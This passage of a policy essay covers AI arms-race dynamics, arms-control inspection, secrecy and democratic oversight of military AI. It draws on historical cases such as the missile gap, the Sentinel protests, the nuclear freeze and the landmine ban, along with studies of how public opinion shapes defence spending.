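In this model, neither team finds it worth the danger to give up a little safety when nobody knows who is ahead, because doing so is unlikely to decide the race. But if both teams know, a leader with a rival close behind has to give up safety to stay in front. Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in the model. Full information is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, except when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill.

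This need not contradict the game with *p* and *q*, in which more confidence in the rival makes restraint easier, because the two models concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues look at what teams know about each other's capability, whereas *r* concerns what a rival will do with that capability. News that China has almost caught up may lead an American government to cut corners, while proof that China has stopped a programme may let the same government slow down. But secrecy about capability can also hide restraint, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that keeping knowledge secret can make it harder to build trust.

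The model assumes that coming first brings an enormous advantage, so it applies better to a contest over one decisive system than to ordinary purchases of AI for planning or logistics. It also leaves out the public. In a democracy, voters see headlines about a rival's capability too, and a story about a narrowing gap can raise *q* as well as tempt developers.

Experts disagree about whether speed and openness would make a contest safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses competition over artificial general intelligence, which most of its contributors take to mean a system that can match people at valuable tasks across many fields. Sarah Kreps fears that states will miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty about each other's abilities, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.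 Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps worries mainly about wars that begin in error, while Brundage puts more weight on accidents and misuse. Greater openness about capability could reduce the risk of such a war and still increase the risk of an accident.

### Why inspection can reveal too much

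If inspections let each government see that the other was keeping its promise, the public's fear of falling behind would matter much less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that governments often refuse inspections because an inspector looking for banned weapons may also see where the legal ones are and how to attack them.

In the model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be close enough that cheating would probably fail, but not so close that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible. If openness carried no military risk, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

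Iraq shows how badly outsiders can misread a country's resistance to inspections. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but his government still obstructed inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and a search of his palaces would have revealed how his guards protected him at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Voters could easily make the same mistake about a rival country that turned inspectors away from its AI facilities.

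Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles after the Americans devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military opposed inspections largely to hide its waste and incompetence. Governments may therefore exaggerate the danger of openness, and the public has few ways to check.

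AI is a hard case for arms control. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because ships are large and do not look like civilian goods. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write that states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical and monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military AI recognisable.

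Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition to arms control as mostly a consequence of this trade-off. In their account, hawks object because the other side will not allow inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Putnam gives domestic politics a larger independent role. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a campaign to limit military AI may achieve more by supporting research on safer ways to inspect than by persuading more voters to dislike an arms race.

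In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the obstacle is that China and Russia want to overturn the status quo the United States is trying to preserve, so they do not share its interest in stability. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that such motives need not prevent a deal, because sufficient monitoring would catch cheating by a hostile state as quickly as cheating by a frightened one. But this assumes that the hostile state agrees to be monitored. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

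### Whether "race" is the right word

Brundage and others call the competition between the United States and China a race because each side has reason to fear the other's progress and to speed up in response. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China partly to keep a military advantage. On this view, avoiding the word "race" would only hide a contest already under way. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a government may attack a rival's AGI programme because it expects it to produce a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is technically possible.

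The objection to calling this competition a race is that nobody has agreed on a finish line. That collection's editors did not define "race" for contributors, and they cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five races between the United States and China alone. A country can lead in one while trailing in another. Much of the competition is also between companies selling to civilians, and better software in a Chinese hospital does not make Americans less secure.

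People who call the competition a race assume, often without saying so, that the prize for winning is large. In the game, racing alone has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. If being first brought no lasting advantage and the payoff for racing alone were only 2, a government that expected its rival to show restraint would do the same, even if its own public were indifferent (*p* = 0). Researchers have run experiments on whether calling the competition a race changes what people support.

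The word "race" describes some parts of the competition better than others. It suits offensive cyber work, where finding a flaw before the other side does can matter a great deal, but it suits office software poorly, because an army that adopts a good writing tool a year late loses little more than time.

### Whether democracies are at a disadvantage

If only American voters can punish their government for racing, the United States may restrain itself while China does not. The game shows how this could happen. Open debate makes the problem worse because Beijing can read in American newspapers that Washington is about to hold back, and it can safely take advantage if it faces no penalty for racing. This outcome is more likely if Trachtenberg is right about Chinese and Russian aims.

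But the argument requires a very determined public. In the game, one-sided restraint happens only when *p* is above 2 + *q*, so voters must object to racing more than they mind falling behind. A penalty that large is hard to imagine at present, given how low AI ranked among people's concerns in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. The game leaves out partial restraint, however. Public pressure could delay a contract or drive away a supplier long before it stopped a programme.

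Authoritarian governments also face constraints at home. Putnam notes that Japan's constitution, as officials interpreted it in 1930, gave the military a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In the game, *p* could come from generals who distrust a weapon or a finance ministry that does not want to pay for it, although such groups may equally push for more arms. Jervis's point about pressing domestic concerns applies to any state with other uses for its money. If *p* is above 1 in China for reasons like these, Beijing's best response to visible American restraint is to show restraint too, not to exploit it.

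Open societies may have an advantage in negotiations. Their legislatures can strengthen a negotiator's position, and Coe and Vaynman argue that a country gives up less by accepting inspections when its press already reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites. American AI companies have fit that description less well since they began running models on classified networks. An inspector visiting one to check a limit on military AI might now be close to the secrets the Pentagon wants to protect.

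## Arguments for secrecy and for disclosure in military AI

Governments keep many of the same secrets from their own citizens that they keep from foreign inspectors. This is a problem in a democracy, because the armed forces act in citizens' name and citizens should be able to judge what they do. The Hoover Institution describes a conflict between voting, which depends on free information, and intelligence work, which depends on restricting it. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out that an incumbent's rivals need information too, since they cannot criticize a failure they don't know about.

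Some facts lose their value once published. If an army announced that its image-recognition model mistook tanks under netting for farm machinery, its enemy would cover its tanks with netting. The army would lose almost nothing by announcing that a person must approve every strike. It is harder to decide whether to disclose information that falls between these two examples.

### Secret acts under public rules

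Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. The details of the action may still be kept secret. For example, police who plan to raid a mafia cannot announce the date, but they can say openly that they carry out surprise raids.

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, gives a similar answer for democratic governments. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) summarises his two conditions: the secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The second condition means that a government may hide a decision only if citizens can openly debate the rule that lets it do so. For example, after public debate, a parliament might pass a law that lets the army hide where it uses a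 targeting system but requires it to report any civilian deaths.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view, that secrecy could sometimes make an act right and that this opinion should stay fairly secret. A defence ministry that denied having any secret uses of AI would be acting consistently with this view, while one that refused to confirm or deny a particular system could still meet Thompson's condition, provided the public had debated the grounds for refusing and someone checked that the ministry kept to them.

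The weakness of this approach is that almost any rule can be published if it is vague enough. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, objects that the directive gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides. For military AI, Thompson's condition therefore also needs to require that a citizen can tell from the rule which uses it allows. A contract that allows all lawful uses meets that standard only if the citizen also knows how government lawyers interpret the law.

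Someone also has to decide what the state may keep secret. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues that citizens disagree about what they need to know, so the political process that gives them a right to information also sets its limits. This means the state helps decide what it may withhold. In Serbia, the intelligence agency refused to release classified information to a Belgrade campaign group, despite an order from the country's information commissioner. The group's case depended on the commissioner being outside the agency and having the power to overrule it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the group in 2013.

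### Why oversight might raise support

Secrecy is useful against rivals, but once officials can choose what to hide, citizens can no longer monitor how they use secrecy. The political scientist Michael Colaresi calls this the secrecy dilemma. The publisher's summary of his book *Democracy Declassified* on NetGalley links that discretion to Watergate and to domestic spying in France, Norway and Canada. Colaresi proposes strong oversight and delayed disclosure, after the facts have lost most of their military value. He argues that this can increase public support for security policy, because people have better reason to trust officials who expect someone to check their claims.

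An invented example shows how this could work without revealing anything today. Suppose a government claims that a secret targeting system is accurate, and that 60 of every 100 such systems really are. If officials make the claim about all 100, it tells the public nothing, and a sensible citizen still puts the chance at 60%. Now suppose that officials fear a later review, so they make the claim for only 10 of the 40 inaccurate systems. The public then hears it 70 times, and it is true 60 times:

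60 / 70 ≈ 86%

The citizen has seen no secret documents, but she has reason to believe the claim more than before.

The example assumes that officials care about being found out years later. A president in a final term may not, but a colonel who hopes to become a general or a company that wants the next contract probably does, so delayed disclosure may discipline them more than the politicians above them. Officials can also adapt by moving sensitive discussions from paper to conversation, a risk that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in freedom-of-information systems. Avoiding a record would be harder with targeting software that logs every recommendation and approval, unless its users can switch the log off.

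### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, thinks AI will make this kind of checking much harder. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes AI as one black box inside another. Classification hides an agency's decisions from outsiders, and the AI's workings are obscure even to the officials who use it. She worries that it will be harder to tell whether those officials acted lawfully and competently, why they acted, and who was responsible for a mistake.

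An investigator can ask a human analyst why she flagged a house as a target, and question her further if the answer sounds wrong. When a model flags the house, its operators may know only its inputs and outputs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that this hampers both supervision during an operation and review afterwards. Developers can build tools that explain a system's behaviour, but the explanations may be plausible without being true.

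Deeks writes in *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center extract from her book, that government lawyers will also struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train a model, and so to find out whether the government collected any of it illegally. Influence shifts to the engineers, who decide which outcomes a model should favour and may have no legal training. US intelligence officials have already misunderstood how surveillance tools worked, even ones that did not involve AI, and so misdescribed them to the secret oversight court.

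Frontier models also change more often than most weapons do. A supplier may replace a model several times a year, and each new version may make different mistakes. If a committee reviewed a model in March and the supplier replaced it in June, the committee would be relying on tests of software no longer in use. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that training methods and military uses will change too fast for fixed rules alone, so Congress also needs to exercise continuing oversight.

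Buying AI from private suppliers adds to the secrecy. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors (Miller Center extract). According to a comment from the University of Oxford (2026), OpenAI privately negotiated the safeguards in its Pentagon agreement, without congressional oversight. Protecting trade secrets justifies less of this secrecy than companies might claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that developers can give more sensitive material to a government that stores it securely.

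AI can respond to a cyber attack faster than a person can, which is a good reason to use it. But Deeks warned in a March 2026 lecture, reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), that a clash between two such tools could grow into a war "almost accidentally". Congress would then be reviewing the conflict after it had started.

At a panel described in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Few legislators can check the mathematics of code-breaking either. He may well be right about a narrow tool that rarely changes, but his argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that is updated often. In both cases, someone outside the agency has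 to see the test results to know whether the system is accurate.

### Deeks's remedies and the objections to them

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposes adapting the American law on covert action, which requires the president to approve a secret operation personally and, in most cases, to tell a few members of Congress before it starts. The president would sign an "AI Determination" before an agency could use a high-risk tool. The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that it was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would have to notify certain committees soon afterwards and keep them informed about serious failures and significant changes. If this took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign instead.

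Much would depend on how Congress defined "high-risk". Deeks's examples include tools that could start a war or use physical force autonomously, and tools that lead directly to someone's detention. Maven is a decision-support system, so it is not clearly among them, but her general test, a "significant risk of loss of life", would probably cover it. If Congress adopted the examples without the test, it could leave out one of the military's most consequential uses of AI.

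She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and an independent oversight board with access to secrets. Her informal checks include foreign allies, who can refuse to cooperate with a system they distrust, and the public, who can influence companies by objecting to unclassified products that resemble secret ones. By September 2025, however, she had become more pessimistic about technology companies as a check, according to Virginia Law Weekly.

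Deeks recommends "radical transparency" with the public about how the military intends to use AI and how it tests its systems. Patel supports the idea but suspects that agencies would publish boilerplate. One way to prevent empty disclosure is to set its consequences in advance. For example, a law could require the military to suspend a system if its error rate rose above a stated limit. There is also a precedent for more substantive disclosure in the law that makes the executive review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for declassification. Patel says the released parts have helped the public understand how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules.

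Patel's harder objection is that notification laws are written for separate events, such as a single covert operation, whereas a battlefield AI system may run all day. Notices about every recommendation would overwhelm a committee, and a single notice about the whole system would soon be out of date. A workable law might require notice when an agency authorises a new kind of use, when a new version performs differently in tests, and after a serious failure.

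Commanders may object that even this would slow them down in war. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids most of the delay. When the government authorised the use of an autonomous system in an offensive cyber operation that might affect civilian infrastructure, it would have to tell a legislative committee within 72 hours, but the committee could not veto the decision. A minister could postpone the committee's full review while the operation continued, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. Deeks's determination has to come before a tool is used, which could be a real burden in an emergency, but it is required for each tool, not each strike.

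Many legislatures could not receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that the laws giving legislators access to secrets often exclude particular operations. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is no longer under way, and Australia's cannot review particular operations at all. By the researchers' reading, only the US intelligence committees could lawfully receive the notice, and only for operations run under intelligence law. Separate US rules cover military cyber operations and require quarterly briefings. The researchers interpreted the statutes themselves and acknowledge that a specialist might read the German law differently.

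A committee with full legal powers can still become too close to the agency it oversees. Its members depend on that agency for information and cannot discuss what they learn with constituents. They may also not want to object. Patel reports Deeks's view that Congress may lack interest in oversight because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China. Legislators generally wait for complaints rather than search for problems, and secrecy removes most of the people who would complain. Malik and colleagues would let committees question the technical staff who reviewed a system, in closed session, because a false written summary is easier to produce than consistent false testimony. They know of no direct test of this idea. It is safer to disclose information to several audiences, including committees, than to committees alone.

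### Who should know what

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats disclosure to the public as the goal, and adds other audiences for information the public could do little with, such as redacted computer code. A judge can also examine material in private and then decide how much to release. The table below applies this approach to military AI. The placements and the reasons for them are original analysis, not a summary of existing law or of any author's proposal. "Cleared" means permitted to see classified material. "Inspectors" covers inspectors general, who investigate an agency from inside it, and independent review boards.

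| | Public | Full legislature | Cleared committees | Inspectors and courts | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of use | Full text, except details an enemy could exploit | Same text | Full text with secret details | Full text and legal opinions | Public text |
| Categories of use | List of tasks | Same list, with spending | Named systems and where they operate | Records of individual uses | Public list |
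| Contract limits | Exact wording | Wording, with notice of changes | Whole contract | Whole contract and correspondence | Exact wording |
| Test results | Who tested the system, for what, and whether it passed | Broad error rates | Full results | Full results and raw data | Methods for all; full results for a cleared group |
| Incidents and civilian harm | Numbers, harm done and AI's role, after a short delay | Same facts, with corrective steps | Prompt notice of serious cases | All logs and evidence | Redacted technical accounts |

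The public and the full legislature should see the rules of use because Thompson's condition depends on open debate, and Congress can hardly amend a secret rule in public. Some details have to stay with cleared committees because they would help an enemy, such as the distance within which a ship's guns fire automatically at anything. Inspectors and courts also need the legal opinions, because an agency can follow its own interpretation of a rule and still break the rule. Outside experts can work from the public text and might show, for instance, that nobody can properly check a target in the ten seconds that a procedure allows.

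Voters need to know the categories of military AI use, such as recommending targets or translating intercepted calls, but not which model is used in which country. A rival with those details could try to deceive the model. A list of tasks is enough for experts to say where the risks are likely to be. The full legislature should also see what each category costs, since it approves the spending, while committees need to know which models are used and where so they can ask useful questions. Only inspectors and courts need records of individual uses, which show whether a system approved for translation is being used to pick targets.

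Contract limits on military AI are the easiest secrets to disclose. Their wording reveals little about how to defeat a system. It might tell a rival what one supplier's model will not do, but that is of little use when several suppliers are available. The legislature needs to know when limits change so it can decide whether to make them law. Committees should see the whole contract, because another clause may cancel a limit. Inspectors and courts need the correspondence to settle what the parties meant. Experts can find gaps in the wording. The University of Oxford comment, for example, notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

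Test results are the most dangerous information to leak, because a list of a system's failures shows adversaries how to fool it. The public should learn what the military tested and whether the system passed, and the full legislature should get error rates too broad to reveal particular weaknesses. Committees need the full results to challenge an agency's claims, and inspectors need the raw data in case the agency has chosen its tests selectively. Since few legislators can interpret such results, a small cleared group of outside experts should see them too, while other experts can criticise the published methods.

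Secrecy about weaknesses protects some systems better than others. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares arguments against openness in AI with older arguments in computer security, where many specialists distrust defences that work only if attackers don't know how they are built. A rival cannot easily experiment with a secret missile sensor, but it can buy access to the public version of a commercial model and look for flaws. Hiding such a model's general weaknesses may mostly keep them from voters. For specific flaws, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends first warning the people who can fix them.

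The risk of leaks is a weaker argument for hiding civilian harm. People near a strike know that it happened, and the enemy usually does too, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from voters at home. A short delay before disclosure gives the military time to check the facts and move its forces. The full legislature should also learn what the military changed afterwards, so that it can judge whether to fund the system again. Committees need prompt notice in case the same fault is still killing people. Inspectors and courts need the logs to establish whether the software, its operator or the intelligence was at fault. Engineers outside the agency could use redacted accounts to look for the same fault in related systems.

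Some subjects need both an open and a secret hearing. In February 2026, Common Cause's *Congressional Oversight Letter re DOD AI* asked Congress to question Defense Secretary Hegseth in both settings about "all lawful uses." Members could ask in the open session what the Pentagon thought the term allowed, and in the closed session what the Pentagon had done.

### What disclosure can do for a rival's trust

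In the game of restraint and racing, each government's choice depends partly on *r*, its estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Publishing a limit could slightly raise Beijing's estimate of American restraint, because an official who wanted to break the limit would have to hide the breach from legislators, inspectors and the supplier's staff, any of whom might object. Reporting the military's own failures could also help, because a government that admits embarrassing accidents is more believable when it says that a cyber attack was an accident too.

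The Chinese government could not see what a committee with security clearances saw, and publishing a rule would not prove that the software followed it. Closer inspections would risk revealing too much to the inspectors, and a later president could change the rule anyway.

Deeks expects little from agreements between rivals. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), she predicted that small groups of like-minded states would develop national security AI according to their own values, and would use espionage, sanctions and prosecutions against adversaries who misused it. In a March 2026 lecture, she still thought domestic oversight was more promising, because limits between states are so hard to enforce. American disclosure would also not directly increase American trust in China. China would have to publish something credible of its own, or American spies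 would have to find out what it was doing.

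## What earlier arms races and weapons campaigns show

In the late 1950s American spies found out a good deal about Soviet weapons, but the government kept the evidence secret, and about half the country went on wrongly believing in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviet Union. This is one of four cases from before AI in which the public got involved in decisions about weapons. In the others, residents objected to missile bases near their homes, millions of Americans voted for a halt to the nuclear arms race, and campaigners persuaded most of the world's governments to ban landmines. People remember these cases because the public took part, so the cases make public involvement seem more common than it is.

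### The missile gap, 1957–61

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. A country that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably fire a nuclear warhead at Washington, and according to the magazine American Heritage, this reasoning spread from experts to journalists to the public. Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles, and the figure was still 47% in 1960 (Burkee 2004).

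Americans who believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles were wrong. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that he told his son the real number mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. Americans exaggerated too. The US Air Force, which stood to operate many of the missiles built in response, produced some of the highest estimates.

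Much of the missile gap argument was about the future. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, traces it to intelligence estimates that the Soviets might have more intercontinental missiles than the United States at some point between 1960 and 1964. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators the Soviet lead might reach 3 to 1, days after insisting there was no gap. He added that American bombers and submarines would make up the difference. President Eisenhower's opponents went much further, claiming that a Soviet lead in missiles would stop the United States from deterring an attack.

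The public did little about its fear except vote. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points. Many things could have decided an election that close, although Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, attributes much of the victory to the issue.

Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not worry him "one iota", but he agreed to raise defence spending to a level he considered unnecessary. This is better evidence of public pressure than anything Kennedy did, because Kennedy had campaigned for a build-up. According to Preble, Kennedy won two extra appropriations within months of taking office, which together raised the defence budget by more than 15%. In September 1961, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 based on new satellite photographs, but the build-up continued.

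Public alarm may have accompanied the increase in spending without causing it. Legislators, scientists and defence firms all argued for more spending, and several of them stood to gain from it. Eisenhower may have given way to them, and the public may have taken its fear from them, as elite-cue theory would predict. Some of the 1961 money also had a different purpose, since Kennedy requested it that July in response to the Berlin crisis.

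Secrecy made the false belief hard to correct. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding a large missile force, but Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without revealing the flights. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the areas the planes had not covered also left room for dispute. Kennedy received an intelligence briefing on Soviet missiles during the campaign, and historians still disagree about how much he knew. He said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. That was also the safer error politically because, in terms of the game of restraint and racing, voters imposed a high penalty for falling behind (*q*) and almost none for buying missiles the country did not need.

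### The Sentinel protests, 1967–69

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of 17 bases with interceptor missiles that could stop a small nuclear attack, chiefly one from China. Many Americans had no opinion about missile defence, and those who had one tended to support it. People who lived near the planned bases felt differently. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the army wanted to put some of them on the edges of large cities. Residents feared an accident and feared that a base would make their suburb a target.

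From late 1968, residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle packed public meetings about the planned Sentinel anti-missile system and complained to their members of Congress. Physicists from nearby laboratories came to explain how the system worked and why it might fail.

The new Nixon administration suspended work on Sentinel in February 1969 and a month later replaced it with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment to protect missile silos in thinly populated areas. Opponents tried to stop Safeguard too, but lost in August when the Senate split 50–50 and the vice-president broke the tie. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited missile defenses, and the United States finished only one base, in North Dakota, which it closed in 1976.

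The government stopped work within weeks of the residents' largest meetings, which suggests that the residents influenced the decision. But the country was also turning against military spending. *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980) describes significant shifts in opinion on such spending over the decades, and this was one of the sharpest. In 1967, people who wanted to spend more on defence outnumbered those who wanted to spend less by 5 percentage points. By 1968, with the war in Vietnam going badly, those who wanted to spend less were ahead by 33 points.

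Local protest and nuclear strategy each explain well why the administration dropped the city bases and kept the missiles, which national mood alone does not explain. In strategic terms, defending silos protects a country's ability to retaliate, whereas defending cities can look to a rival like preparation for a first strike. Nixon could please the suburbs and follow his strategists with the same decision, so the outcome does not show which of the two moved him. Either way, the residents got the missiles out of their neighbourhoods without ending the programme.

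### The nuclear freeze, 1980–84

The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with both countries stopping at the same time and under inspection. Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, drafted the proposal in 1980, and within a few years about seven in ten Americans supported it in polls. But support fell steeply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviets could cheat or would end up ahead. People wanted a limit that the rival would also keep, which is consistent with strong feelings against both racing and falling behind.

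Americans expressed their concern about nuclear weapons through activism and votes as well as in polls. In April 1982 a group called Ground Zero organised a week of events about what a nuclear war would do to American cities. On 12 June up to a million people marched in New York. That autumn a proposal for a nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine.

The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze, and President Reagan opposed it throughout, arguing that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. In the 1960s the Soviets had rejected an American freeze proposal because it would have kept them in second place. A government that believes it is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze,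 and both governments can believe they are behind at the same time.

Reagan opened talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982, and from January 1984 he spoke about the Soviet Union in a milder tone. Scholars disagree about how much the movement had to do with this. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest pushed the administration to negotiate sooner and more flexibly than it wanted to. Some of that pressure came through Congress, where moderate members used their votes on the MX missile in 1983 to obtain changes in the American negotiating position. David Meyer, who studies social movements, is more sceptical. In his account, politicians weakened the movement by adopting its language and diluting its proposal, while the weapons programmes went ahead.

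These views can be reconciled, because a movement can affect when talks begin without getting what it asked for. But the freeze campaign is not the only possible explanation for the timing. Reagan had offered talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the American campaign peaked, when large protests in Western Europe were worrying allied governments. He also disliked nuclear weapons himself. The treaty that abolished the intermediate-range missiles came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and the freeze campaign had largely faded. The movement may well have hastened the talks of 1982, but the case that it produced the treaty is weak.

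The freeze campaign also did not start the public's turn against Reagan's military build-up. In 1981, people who wanted more defence spending outnumbered those who wanted less by 40 points, but in 1982 they trailed by 5. Support began to fall before the end of 1981, months before Ground Zero Week and the New York march, so the organisers were probably recruiting from a public whose opinion had already shifted.

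All of this did little for the movement at the polls. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan, who opposed it. Many Americans must have agreed with Mondale on the freeze but voted for Reagan anyway.

### The landmine campaign

Few people outside the armed forces gave landmines much thought before the 1990s. Campaigners, including medical charities that treated the victims, made an objection anyone could understand. They argued that a child can set off a mine as easily as a soldier can, and that mines remain dangerous long after a war is over.

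Six organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it. Survivors spoke to diplomats, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in front of international press.

Governments were already discussing land mines at the United Nations, but those talks worked by consensus, so any state could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside those talks and sign it by the end of the following year. More than 120 did so in December 1997, and 162 states now belong to the treaty, but the United States, China and Russia do not. President Clinton had wanted an exception for South Korea, where American commanders counted on mines to slow an invasion, but the other governments refused.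 Because the United States is not bound by the treaty, its presidents have since been able to tighten and loosen their own rules on mines, and in 2024 President Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

The United States has not joined the treaty banning landmines, but the American public had some effect on its policy. In 1992, well before the treaty existed, Congress suspended exports of mines in an effort led by Senator Patrick Leahy. But it is hard to find an American politician who lost office over landmines.

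The treaty may also have succeeded largely because states gave up little by signing it. Many of them had no plans to use mines, and a group of retired American generals had said publicly in 1996 that the US could do without them. Where commanders thought mines mattered, as in Korea, the campaign failed. Fear of a rival has also reversed some of its success. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all democracies that border Russia, withdrew from the treaty. The moral case against mines was the same as in 1997, but going without them now seemed more dangerous.

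### Whether defence spending follows opinion

A single case has too many possible explanations. Defence budgets offer a better test because Congress sets one every year and American pollsters have asked for decades whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence.

In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, Hartley and Russett (1992) used these polls to test whether changes in opinion lead to changes in military spending, after accounting for other influences. They found a consistent effect, smaller than that of Soviet military spending or the gap between Soviet and American spending, but larger than that of the federal deficit or hostile Soviet behaviour towards the United States. Russett, Hartley and Murray wrote in a later article, *The End of the Cold War, Attitude Change, and the Politics of Defense Spending*, that Soviet spending and public preferences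 had made the ups and downs of the American budget largely predictable during the Cold War.

Public opinion alone accounts for about 65% of the variation in the next year's growth in real defence spending from 1966 to 1989. Opinion here is the balance between people who wanted more spending and people who wanted less, adjusted for everyone in between. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, studied the first defence bill of Reagan's presidency and found that House members responded to what their own districts wanted. That bill began a build-up that raised defence spending by 40% in real terms over five years.

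Some of this responsiveness was for show. Richard Stubbing, a former defence analyst in the White House budget office, described how the Pentagon padded its requests so that Congress could cut them in public without touching anything the generals needed. Still, officials seem to have felt constrained. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that the Soviets developed weapons faster because they faced "no funding restraints imposed by public opinion".

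Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, asked the reverse question: does the public notice what the government does and adjust? A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm. If the public works the same way, its demand for more defence spending should fall after Congress provides more. Wlezien measured net support for more spending, which is the percentage who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". He measured fear of the Soviet Union by net dislike, the percentage who disliked Russia minus the percentage who liked it. For 1977 to 1991 his estimate, rounded, was:

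Change in net support = 11.5 + 0.66 × (change in net dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in net dislike last year) − 2.7 × (real percentage growth in defence appropriations)

Suppose Congress raises the defence budget by 10% and feelings about Russia stay the same. Net support for a further rise then falls by about 15 points:

11.5 − 2.7 × 10 = −15.5

Net dislike of the Soviet Union would have to rise by about 23 points in the same year to cancel that fall. A budget increase of about 4.3% would leave net support where it was, so in this period the amount of defence spending the public wanted grew a little every year even without other changes.

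Fifteen years is a small sample, and the equation's predictions are typically off by about 7 points. But leaving out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, barely changes the result, and a study of five democracies found the same pattern. This pattern helps explain why support for more spending collapsed in those two years, since most of the people who had wanted an increase stopped asking for one after Reagan delivered it.

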